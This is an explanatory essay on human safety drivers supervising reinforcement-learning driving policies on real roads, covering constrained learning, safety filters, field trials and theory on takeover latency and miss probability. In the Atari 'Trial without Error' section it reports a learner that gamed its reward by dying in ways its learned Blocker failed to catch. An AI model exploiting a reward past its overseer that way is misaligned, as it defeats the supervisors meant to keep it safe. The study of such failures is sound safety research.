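# Human safety drivers as the safeguard in on-road trials of learned driving

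## What a safety driver is and what the role stands in for

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, watches an automated system drive it, and takes control when necessary. Companies also call this person a test driver, vehicle operator or specialist. Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026 still require manufacturers to begin testing with a safety driver on board before moving to driverless operation, as Transport Topics reported in *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

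A safety driver matters most when the driving software is learned. Engineers can inspect driving rules they write by hand. But a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the car senses to steering and speed commands, is a large set of numbers, and nobody can easily predict from them what the car will do at the next bend. When developers first ran such policies on real roads, they put someone in the seat who could take over, and did not usually build a safety limit into the learning itself.

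### Learning by trial and error in a car

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each moment it has a description of its situation, the *state*, which in a car might be a camera image plus the current speed and steering angle. It picks an *action*, such as a new steering angle and target speed, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going. It then adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward over time. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes an early trial on a real car in which the reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control.

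A learner has to try other actions to discover whether any of them beats its current choice. Deliberately varying actions in this way is called *exploration*. A bad try in a simulator only requires a restart, but on a road, a random push on the steering at the wrong moment can put the car in a ditch or in the oncoming lane. Many of the worst tries come early, because a new policy is close to random. Reducing the randomness helps only up to a point. Kendall and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between the usefulness of the exploration noise and the comfort of the safety driver, since smoother noise is easier for the driver to anticipate but covers fewer of the situations from which the policy could learn.

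### The automated alternatives

One way to put safety into the learning is to keep a second account. Alongside the reward $r$, the designer defines a cost $c$, for instance 1 whenever the car hits something and 0 otherwise. *Constrained reinforcement learning* then looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost at or under a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

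Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many drives under the policy, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to work that Eitan Altman published in 1999. The usual method, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as typical, is to have the learner maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The algorithm raises the weight $\lambda$ while the policy is over its cost limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit.

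For a car on a public road, this is weaker than it may look, because the limit governs an average. If $c$ counts collisions and discounting is negligible, $d = 0.001$ allows an average of one collision per thousand drives, and that collision could happen on the next drive. The penalty also rises only in response to costs that the policy has already incurred, so a learner that starts from nothing, on the road, may have to collide to find out that collisions are penalized. Finally, the average is taken over the real car's behaviour. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a version of the problem in which the expected cost must stay below the limit under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know.

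A stricter requirement would cap the cost at every step, so that the car always keeps a minimum distance from other road users, for example. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard constraints are difficult for learning algorithms to handle, and that engineers often enforce them with a safety filter outside the algorithm.

A *safety filter* is a component between the policy and the car's controls. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to a state from which the car can no longer avoid harm. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the central difficulty is that an action can break no rule now and still make disaster unavoidable later. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to swerve and brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second each second. It needs 25 metres to stop. At 30 metres the car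 is in a *recoverable state*, meaning that it can still avoid harm through some available control action. At 20 metres it hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a crash, so a filter that waited for a violation would act too late.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several designs that handle this with a fallback manoeuvre. Engineers first write a backup policy, such as braking to a stop within the lane, and specify a set of states in which the backup can keep the car safe indefinitely. In the simplest design, model predictive shielding, the filter repeatedly simulates what would happen if the learned policy drove for one more short interval and the backup then took over. If the simulated path avoids harm and ends in the safe set, the learned policy keeps control. Otherwise, the backup drives. Because the filter tests whether the backup would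 work, it will sometimes override a learned policy that would have stayed safe on its own.

These methods need things that the car learning to follow a lane in the 2018 trial did not have. Constrained learning needs a cost signal, so some instrument has to detect dangerous events as they happen. A filter needs a model of how the car moves, an estimate of where the obstacles are, and a backup controller shown to bring the car to safety. Even the modest steering filter that *SEO* (2023) describes uses a model of the vehicle's motion and the distance and angle to an obstacle. The car in the 2018 trial had a single camera and an algorithm that learned no model of the car's motion, and the record of its dangerous moments consisted largely of the safety driver's takeovers.

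The safety driver filled these gaps by judging danger by eye, guessing from experience where the car was heading, and serving as the backup controller. This took little engineering and was sensible, since a competent human driver can handle a range of road situations for which nobody had a proven controller. But a person lacks the regularity of the filter, which can check the policy's output many times a second for a whole shift. A person also takes time to react. If the driver needs one second to react to the obstacle in the example above, the car travels 20 metres before it starts to brake, so the driver must begin to respond at 45 metres instead of 25.

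### The job in the seat

After a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the operators' job in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's operators had to watch both the road and the behaviour of the automation, keeping their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal so that they could take over fast. They also had to note unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard and step in during emergencies. An operator could switch the automation off by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console.

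AVSC (2019), a best-practice guide from an industry body called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, reduces the job to anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle during them. Anticipation is the more unusual task, because a safety driver must predict not only other people, as any driver does, but also a vehicle whose behaviour may have changed with the previous night's software update.

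A *takeover* is the moment a person assumes control from the automation, whether or not the system asked for it. An *intervention* is a takeover the person starts on their own judgement, and some learning algorithms use interventions as a training signal. A *disengagement* is any switch from automated to manual driving, whether the person or the system initiates it. California's legal definition, which governed the counts companies reported until 2026, was narrower. It covered only deactivations that followed a detected failure or that safe operation required. AVSC avoids the word because people use it for any switch-off, including for a rest break.

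The most important difference for safety is whether the car warns the operator. NTSB investigators found that when Uber's car was about to leave its mapped area, it sounded an early alert for the operator to take control, then sounded a second alert and began to slow if nobody responded. A sensor fault or a problem with data recording could end automated driving abruptly, with an alert at that moment. But when the system detected an emergency that called for very hard braking, it gave no alert at the outset. Uber planned for the operator to see the hazard and act.

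In that last case the person faces a *silent failure*, an automation error that comes with no warning, so the person must notice it unaided. Uber's missing alert was a design decision, which engineers can reverse. Other silent failures are harder to remove because a system cannot warn of a mistake it has not detected. If a car's software classifies a pedestrian as a harmless object, it detects no error that would trigger an alarm.

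### Test drivers and customers

People who use driving automation in their own cars also supervise it, and they are easily confused with safety drivers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to Level 2, the human remains the driver and must supervise all the time. At Level 3, the system drives but can hand control back with some notice. At Level 4, the system must deal with problems within its operating conditions without falling back on a driver, as CleanTechnica explained in *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021).

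An SAE automation level describes what engineers intend the finished system to do. The NTSB reported that Uber's test car was intended to be Level 4, but its operator had to watch the road as constantly as someone driving a car with a Level 2 system. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) accordingly covers test drivers of Level 3 to 5 prototypes and excludes Level 1 and 2 features.

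Safety drivers and customers differ in preparation. Uber's operators went through at least three weeks of classroom, closed-course and road training, and AVSC wants test drivers who expect the system to fail. A customer has an ordinary licence and a car sold as a finished product. Both groups' attention may fade in much the same way, though, and NTSB drew on crashes of Level 2 cars when it discussed Uber's operator. Evidence about customers is therefore relevant to safety drivers, but it carries less weight because safety drivers are trained, and how much less is hard to quantify.

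### Delay and misses

Two quantities describe how well a supervisor performs. *Takeover latency* is the time from the onset of a hazard, or from a takeover request, to the supervisor's first effective control action. In a silent failure, it includes the time the supervisor takes to notice. *Miss probability* is the share of dangerous automation errors that the supervisor fails to correct in time, including those the supervisor notices but responds to too slowly.

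The rate of uncorrected failures is the automation's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures that the supervisor doesn't correct, as Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) explain in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*. These two factors are linked. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that supervision gets harder as the automation matures. As a hypothetical example, if a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses one error in 100, an error goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If the car errs a tenth as often but the supervisor misses one error in ten, the rate is still one uncorrected error every 100,000 miles.

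Psychologists have names for two ways this can happen. The *vigilance decrement*, which can set in within a shift, is the tendency to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer one watches for them. *Automation complacency*, which can develop over months, is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically after long experience of it working well.

Koopman and Osyk argue that a credible safety case has to show that the supervisor is alert, responds in time and manages failures adequately, and that the automation fails in ways a human can supervise. A job description doesn't establish any of this. A person can act as the constraint only if their response delay and probability of missing a failure are low enough on real roads and over whole shifts.

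## Road trials in which a car learned while a person supervised

Researchers had a real car learn by trial and error before the current wave of deep learning. *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes* (Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp, 2007) describes a robot car that learned to steer from data it gathered while driving, without a simulator or a model of how the car behaves. Riedmiller and colleagues report that the learning took less than 20 minutes. The car followed a path of GPS coordinates over ground without obstacles. Its reward depended on how far it strayed from that path, so calculating it required no human judgement.

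Later trials gave the human more to do. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists two ways to let a policy explore in a real car without damage: an automatic measure that takes control when the policy leaves the road, or a safety driver. The 2018 lane-following trial used a safety driver, whose takeovers also provided the learning signal.

### The 250-metre road

Kendall and colleagues modified a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kilograms, so that a computer could control its steering, brake and throttle. They ran it on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The Twizy can reach 80 km/h, but an episode (one attempt at driving the road) ended automatically if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

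That cap made supervision much easier. At 10 km/h a car covers 2.8 metres each second, and with firm braking it stops in about half a metre, so a driver who takes a full second to react can still stop it within 3.5 metres.

Each episode began with the car in the centre of the lane and the policy in control. When the car left the lane and got into what Kendall and colleagues call an unrecoverable position, the safety driver took over and the episode ended. "Unrecoverable" presumably means that the policy could not recover, since the driver evidently could. Touching the brake, throttle or steering switched the automation off, and the car also had a mode switch and an emergency stop.

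The reward was the car's forward speed. If $v_t$ is the speed at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and the driver takes over at step $T$, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} v_t\,\Delta t = \text{distance driven before the takeover}$$

The match with distance is exact only if later rewards count in full. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counted for about 35% of an immediate one. Training therefore gave much more weight to avoiding a takeover in the next few steps than to avoiding a later one.

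In this design, the driver's takeover latency affects the reward. If the driver reacts a second late at 10 km/h, the policy is rewarded for an extra 2.8 metres, which is a lot when a random policy drives about 7 metres in total. In the simulator that Kendall and colleagues built to tune their algorithm, ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy. A hesitant driver would presumably have made the real trial less safe and also worse for learning.

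### What else the driver did

The safety driver also ran the experiment, using four commands that Kendall and colleagues call tasks. *Train* ran an episode with exploration noise and then updated the policy. *Test* ran the current policy without noise or updates. *Undo* discarded an episode and restored the model to its earlier state, and *done* ended the session.

*Undo* was necessary because the driver sometimes had a good reason to stop a car that was driving well, often because someone else wanted to use the private road. The algorithm could not distinguish a takeover made to let another car through from one made because the policy was steering off the road. Without *undo*, it would have treated good steering as a failure in the first case. So the driver had to make the takeovers and also judge which ones should count against the policy.

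Between episodes, the driver also had to manoeuvre the Twizy back to the centre of the lane, a reset that a simulator can do automatically. This took about 10 seconds. During the same break, the on-board computer updated the policy, which took about 25 seconds.

During training episodes, the driver was supervising a policy plus deliberate noise. To each command the software added a disturbance $x_t$ that evolved as

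$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh random number at each step, $\sigma$ sets the size of the random pushes, and $\theta$ sets how strongly the disturbance returns to its average $\mu$. A larger $\theta$ or a smaller $\sigma$ favours the driver's comfort over useful exploration.

In simulation, Kendall and colleagues chose exploration noise parameters of $\theta = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, with the noise halving every 250 episodes, and then adjusted the noise for the real car. Their longest reported training run lasted 35 episodes. If the half-life stayed the same, the noise fell by less than a tenth during that run, so the safety driver faced close to the starting level of noise throughout.

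### Results of the 2018 trial

Kendall and colleagues compared two learned policies with two simple baselines. One learned policy worked directly from camera pixels, and the other used a variational autoencoder, a second network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per disengagement in test | Disengagements in test |
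|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no disengagement | 0 |

The better policy learned impressively quickly, driving the whole road after covering less than one length of it in training. But these are the best results for each method, and multiplying out the figures for each of the two baselines gives about 250 metres, which suggests that a test was a single pass along the road the car had trained on. The results are good evidence that such learning is possible, but they give little indication of how reliably it works.

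I find the pace of the episodes more informative about supervision than the final score. There were 11 episodes in 15 minutes and 35 in 37 minutes, or roughly one a minute.

 

Most of them presumably ended in a takeover, after an average of less than 20 metres. A driver who expects the car to fail within seconds has little time to stop paying attention or start trusting it, so the trial tested human supervision under nearly ideal conditions.

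Kendall and colleagues note that rewarding the car for distance driven without a takeover, as they did, may teach it to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across oncoming traffic in the UK. A car that only turned left might go a long way between takeovers and still be useless for reaching a given address. They suggest making the reward depend on the navigation command, but had no occasion to test this because their trial used a single lane.

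They also expect the training signal to weaken as the policy improves, because interventions become rarer. Supervision would tend to weaken too.

### Campus roads in Tianjin

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle in a harder setting, the roads of Tianjin University, among ordinary pedestrians, bicycles and cars. Their algorithm, H-DSAC, has no hand-written reward and learns from the supervisor's interventions. It treats the human's action as good and the action it replaced as bad. The supervisor could intervene at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

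The trial used an unmanned ground vehicle, a research platform with lidar (a laser range sensor), cameras and radar. Its policy received input that was easier to interpret than the Twizy's. Detection software turned the surroundings into 240 distance readings, and the policy also received the vehicle's position in the lane and the next 30 checkpoints on its route.

The vehicle kept driving under supervision for 100,000 steps, with no division into training episodes. Li and colleagues describe this as approximately two hours, but at their stated rate of ten steps a second it comes to 2 hours and 47 minutes.

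For the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the supervisor took over often. The takeover rate then fell until about step 40,000, by which time the vehicle could drive straight, though its speed still oscillated. Around step 50,000, more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles were added to the training, and the takeover rate jumped. The rate had fallen again by step 60,000, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route unaided. In later tests it also handled a second route, including an intersection with heavy traffic.

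Traffic was a natural part of the campus, but if the complex encounters began only around step 50,000, the nearly random early policy probably drove where there was little to hit. That was sensible, and it means the supervisor was not the only safeguard. The jump in takeovers came after more than an hour in which the vehicle had mostly been improving. A supervisor who knows the next stage will be harder can prepare for it, but traffic on a public road may change without notice.

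Li and colleagues do not state the vehicle's driving speed, so it is hard to judge how much time the supervisor had to react. They also do not report how many takeovers on the road were late or missed.

The H-DSAC researchers did count collisions in simulation, where a person watched a screen and could take over with a gaming wheel. Training with H-DSAC had an average safety cost of about 32 over 50,000 steps, with each collision counting as one. The human drove for about 14,800 of those steps. A human who drove for 50,000 steps had a safety cost of 23. The closest algorithm without human help averaged about 370 per 50,000 steps over a much longer run.

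Supervision therefore seems to have prevented most collisions, but some happened while a person was watching a policy they knew to be poor. The person may have caused some of these collisions while in control, and a simulated crash hurts nobody, so the rate does not apply to the campus. Still, it is the closest figure to a count of supervision failures in either learning trial.

### Moving the learning off the road

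Other researchers train a policy in simulation and have a person supervise only the trained policy in the car. *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021) describes policies that learned in a simulator built from real driving data and then drove a full-size Lexus. The researchers collected the data at about 30 km/h but tested the policies at about 15 km/h for safety. They counted an intervention whenever the test driver took control. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (2022) reports tests in a closed car park in Leuven, Belgium, of policies trained in simulation, some of which the researchers then fine-tuned with real-world data. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes transferring a policy from simulation to a real vehicle.

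A policy that stays fixed during the drive is easier to supervise, because it adds no exploration noise and the driver can get to know how it behaves. But testing a fixed policy provides no evidence about whether a person can keep a car safe while it learns.

In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a safety filter, instead of a person, make the corrections while a real vehicle learned. A human driver first recorded 24 demonstrations of passing obstacles, 12 on each side. The vehicle then practised on two obstacle courses while the filter checked its actions. The filter uses *barrier functions*, numbers that stay at or above zero while the vehicle is safe, and limits how quickly each may fall. For example, if the number is spare clearance in metres and may fall by at most half per step, 4 metres may shrink to 2 in one step but not to 1.

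On the course where an obstacle blocked one of the demonstrated routes, the filter corrected 4.31% of actions from a policy that had only imitated the demonstrations and 0.68% of actions from the refined policy. With the filter's corrections switched off, the refined policy succeeded in all 20 trials on each training course and in 19 of 20 on a new cornering course. A fixed controller built on the same barrier conditions succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on the new course, and Li and colleagues show this controller hitting an obstacle. Their safety guarantee assumes that the filter can always find a feasible correction and that the vehicle's motion stays close enough to the model's predictions, so an automatic supervisor can also fail, although its corrections are easier to count than a person's.

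Takeovers from production cars provide far more data. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeover segments from vehicles that drove in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai while drivers or safety testers supervised. The policy did not explore on the road, and the researchers retrained it afterwards. Because people may intervene too late, the researchers included versions of the human corrections that began earlier, in half-second increments.

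Only 22.3% of the raw takeovers concerned obstacle avoidance, while 35.8% concerned navigation, such as a car failing to follow a right turn. Takeovers are therefore a poor measure of dangerous errors. A more basic problem is that the vehicle saved a segment when somebody took over, so the logs would not include errors the supervisor missed, which are needed to estimate how often supervisors miss them.

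### How much supervised driving would be enough

To measure miss probability, researchers would need to find every dangerous error, including those nobody corrected, and check whether the safety driver took over in time. They could review continuous recordings and mark when each hazard began, which would also let them measure takeover latency. Neither the 2018 trial nor the Tianjin road run reports such a count.

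Even a perfect record in a trial this small would prove little about how reliably the driver catches errors. If all 35 episodes of the longer 2018 run had ended in a dangerous error, and the errors were independent, a driver with an 8% chance of missing each one would still correct all 35 in time about one time in twenty. Ruling out a miss probability above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 errors without a miss.

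At the pace of the 2018 trial, a driver could encounter 300 errors in a long working day, but the car was moving at 10 km/h and the driver could expect a failure every minute. If a policy makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, collecting 300 would take about 300,000 miles of supervised driving, most of it uneventful.

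## Theory: when a human supervisor can keep an exploring policy safe

A safety filter comes with a proof that it keeps the system safe under stated assumptions, and those assumptions show what a person has to do in place of the filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that judges each proposed action, and an intervention scheme that replaces the actions the monitor rejects. The guarantee holds if the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor's check and the system starts in a *control-invariant set*. From every state in such a set, some sequence of controls keeps the system inside the set indefinitely.

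A safety driver does all of this alone, but misses some unsafe actions and usually can't stop one before the car has started it. A theory of human supervision has to account for both problems.

### How long the policy can keep going wrong

Write $\tau$ for takeover latency and $\kappa$ for miss probability. Suppose the policy begins a dangerous error when the car is in state $x$, and let $\Phi_t(x)$ be the state the car reaches if the policy drives for another $t$ seconds. Let $R$ be the set of states that are recoverable for this particular driver. The driver can save the situation only if no harm occurs during the delay and

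$$\Phi_\tau(x) \in R$$

In other words, the car must still be recoverable when the driver acts. It isn't enough that it was recoverable when the error began.

Now let $T$ be the time the car takes to leave $R$ with the policy still in control. The driver needs $\tau < T$. If an error that the driver never notices counts as an infinite delay, then

$$\kappa = P(\tau \ge T)$$

$T$ differs from one error to the next, so the same person can have a low miss probability for slow drifts and a high one for sudden swerves. Kim and colleagues review a filter called gatekeeper that computes a closely related quantity, the longest time the learned policy can drive before a backup policy has to take over. A test team could run a similar calculation on recorded drives, with a human's braking as the backup, and compare the resulting times with its drivers' response times.

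The size of $R$ depends on what the driver can do. *Human-AI Safety* points out that a filter with a less effective fallback has to intervene more often and keep the system within a smaller set of states. Similarly, $R$ is smaller for a driver who only brakes than for one who can also steer around an obstacle. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem in simulation, where an automated expert took over from a learned policy after collisions. They went back to the moments before each collision, simulated the expert's plan from there, and found that a "non-negligible fraction" of the plans still ended in a crash. They suggest that the expert relied too much on braking along its planned path, and that some takeovers may have come too late. The expert could read the state of the surrounding traffic directly from the simulator, which no safety driver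 can do.

### A car drifting out of its lane

A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Suppose a steering error gives it a constant sideways acceleration $a$, starting from no sideways speed. It covers a distance $d$ in

$$t = \sqrt{2d/a}$$

At 1 m/s² the car reaches the line in 1.3 seconds, and at 2 m/s² in 0.9 seconds. Neither swerve is violent, and at 50 km/h, in a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, a steering error of less than one degree at the front wheels is enough to produce 1 m/s².

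The driver has less time than this, because the car is already moving sideways when the takeover begins. If the driver steers back with a sideways acceleration $b$, the car drifts another $(a\tau)^2/2b$ before it stops moving towards the line. The latest takeover that keeps it in the lane is therefore at

$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a\,(1 + a/b)}}$$

The table assumes that $b$ is 3 m/s² and that the driver applies it at once.

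| Situation | Time to reach the line | Latest successful takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.1 s |
| Error of 2 m/s² | 0.9 s | 0.7 s |
| The 1 m/s² steering error at half the speed | 2.6 s | 2.5 s |
| Sideways acceleration capped at 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 s | 1.7 s |
| Error of 1 m/s² with the margin doubled to 1.7 m | 1.8 s | 1.6 s |

Lower speed helps most. For a given steering angle, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter. The car follows the same curve but takes twice as long. At 10 km/h, the limit in the 2018 lane-following trial, the car would take 6.5 seconds to reach the line with the steering error in the first row.

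Wider margins and tighter limits on the policy's actions add time more slowly, because the time to the line varies with the square root of the margin divided by the permitted acceleration. To double that time, a team has to quadruple the margin or cut the permitted acceleration to a quarter. A tight limit on steering can also stop the policy from following a sharp bend or swerving around a pedestrian.

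The lane line is a sensible boundary when there is oncoming traffic on the other side, although crossing it is not itself a crash and may do no harm on an empty road.

Formal rules for automated driving allow for a delay followed by a correction. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes one such scheme, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in which the car behind must leave enough room to stop even if it accelerates as hard as it can for the whole reaction time while the car in front brakes as hard as it can. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) applies similar reasoning to sideways motion, with a response time followed by sideways braking. Both calculations need a known upper limit on the reaction time. Engineers can specify that limit for a computer, but there is no obvious limit for a safety driver who has stopped watching.

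A supervisor with a known delay can compensate by acting earlier. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes automatic supervisors, called *shields*, that do this. The researchers derive these safety filters by treating driving as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move. A state's *controllability value* is the largest delay at which the supervisor can still guarantee safety from that state, which is close to $T$ in the model above. In a driving simulator, shields with longer delays had to brake earlier and interfere for longer. The cars avoided every collision in the intersection scenarios tested.

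The drawback was that the shields activated for dangers that often didn't materialise, so they switched on and off several times in one encounter. A safety driver can be similarly cautious by taking over at the first doubt. But the driver doesn't know their own delay in advance, especially in a silent failure, where much of the delay is spent noticing that something is wrong.

### Blocking an action before it runs

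Another way to deal with the delay is to let the person stop an action before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this with learners playing Atari video games. At each step, a person saw the game state and the learner's proposed action. If the action looked catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The researchers slowed the games down so the person could keep up.

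Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose outcomes to treat as catastrophic: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person supervised the learner for about four and a half hours. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the learner for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

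Supervised learners caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well, while unsupervised learners caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate deaths.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner did much worse. Dying at the right moment let the learner repeat the first level and score more points, so the reward favoured deaths that the Blocker did not recognise. After 16 million frames the learner found one, by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The death rate then rose almost to that of an unsupervised learner. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. A supervisor may therefore have a low miss probability on the errors it has seen but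 a high one on those that a learner finds later.

Large penalties without blocking didn't work either, because the learners went on causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Even after one learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. A driving policy that is still learning can relapse too, so an hour of good driving is weak evidence that the next minute will be safe.

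The researchers also made the supervisor's task easier by using only *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which a player can avert by changing course just beforehand. They note that driving involves both locally avoidable dangers and dangers that must be averted earlier. When a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop, blocking its next command won't prevent the crash. The supervisor would have had to recognise the earlier command that made the crash inevitable.

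Then there is the labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But once the learner had mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Had it started there, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts, to teach a rule about the bottom of a screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimate at least a year.

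A car on a road can't pause while a person judges each command. If a policy sends ten commands a second and a person needs 0.8 seconds to judge each one, the car carries out eight commands while the person considers the first. Saunders and colleagues themselves rule out intrinsically high-speed tasks. A safety driver therefore corrects actions instead of blocking them, and delay is not the only difference. Someone who blocks actions sees each one before the car carries it out, and can stop a mistake before it affects the car. A safety driver normally sees only what the car does, so has to wait for the mistake to become visible and then recover from its effects.

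### A bound on harm during training

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, offer a theorem about this kind of supervision. Their method trains a driving policy from the takeovers of a human expert, and the theorem limits the harm that occurs while the two share control:

$$V_{\text{mix}} \le \frac{\epsilon+\kappa}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,K'\epsilon^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- $V_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected total of failures, with later ones counting for less. A failure is a step on which the chosen action leads to an unsafe state.
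- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.99 in training.
- $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the chance, at each step, that the human does something unsafe after taking over.
- $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the chance, at each step, that the human fails to take over when the policy chooses an unsafe action.
- $K'$ is the human's tolerance: the size of the range of actions the human would let through, in the state where that range is widest.

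Both error terms in this formula describe the human, and the policy's error rate does not appear. The theorem is meant to hold even for a policy that chooses something unsafe at every step, so it is very loose for a policy that rarely does.

The proof starts from the harm the human would cause by driving alone, which is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and adds the harm from actions the human lets through. Such an action may lead to an unsafe state immediately, which gives the $\kappa$ term, or put the car somewhere the human could later fail, which gives the $K'$ term.

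That last term appears to contain an error. The line before the final result has $\epsilon$ where the theorem has $\epsilon^2$, and nothing in the proof justifies the change. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K' = 1$ and both human error rates at one in a thousand, the published formula gives a limit of 0.21 failures, while the version that follows from the proof gives 10.1, which is too high to be reassuring.

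The proof also relies on a less secure assumption, that the policy's probability density over actions never exceeds 1. A policy that nearly always picks the same steering angle violates this assumption. The mathematical definition of $\kappa$ measures only how much of the range of possible actions is both unsafe and acceptable to the human, so if that angle is one of those actions, the car could fail repeatedly even when $\kappa$ is tiny.

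For a safety driver, the more serious gap is that the model leaves out reaction time. It assumes that the human replaces an unsafe action in the same step in which the policy proposes it, as in the Atari experiments. In the driving simulator that Huang and colleagues used, a step lasted about 0.13 seconds, so a person who took one second to respond would let through seven or eight unsafe actions. The model also discounts later failures. At that step length, a failure one minute ahead has about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so the theorem is of little use for assessing a whole 65-minute training session.

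The experiment gives some idea of whether a human expert rarely misses, as the theory assumes. One participant, with seven years of driving experience, supervised the policy with hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. The car collided about 30 times in 30,000 steps, or roughly once every two minutes. Huang and colleagues required that the human expert fail no more than once. If that limit applied to the whole session, nearly all the collisions happened because the participant took over late or not at all.

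The miss probability $\kappa$ is the share of dangerous errors that the supervisor misses, and the researchers did not count dangerous errors. The policy drove for about 22,000 steps and its 30 collisions occurred on little more than 0.1% of them, but this low rate per step does not show that $\kappa$ is small. The participant drove for the other 7,800 steps or so. If each takeover lasted 20 steps, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would have been about 390 takeovers. Even if every one had prevented a collision, the participant would have missed about 7% of the dangers.

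Supervision kept the total number of collisions low. The safest algorithm that learned by trial and error without a human, a constrained method that penalises safety violations, had about 1,980 collisions over a million steps. This was 66 times as many as in the supervised run, but only about twice as many per step, so most of the reduction came from finishing the training sooner. The per-step rates are not directly comparable, though, because the human was supervising a policy at its worst, while much of the longer run came after the other policy had improved.

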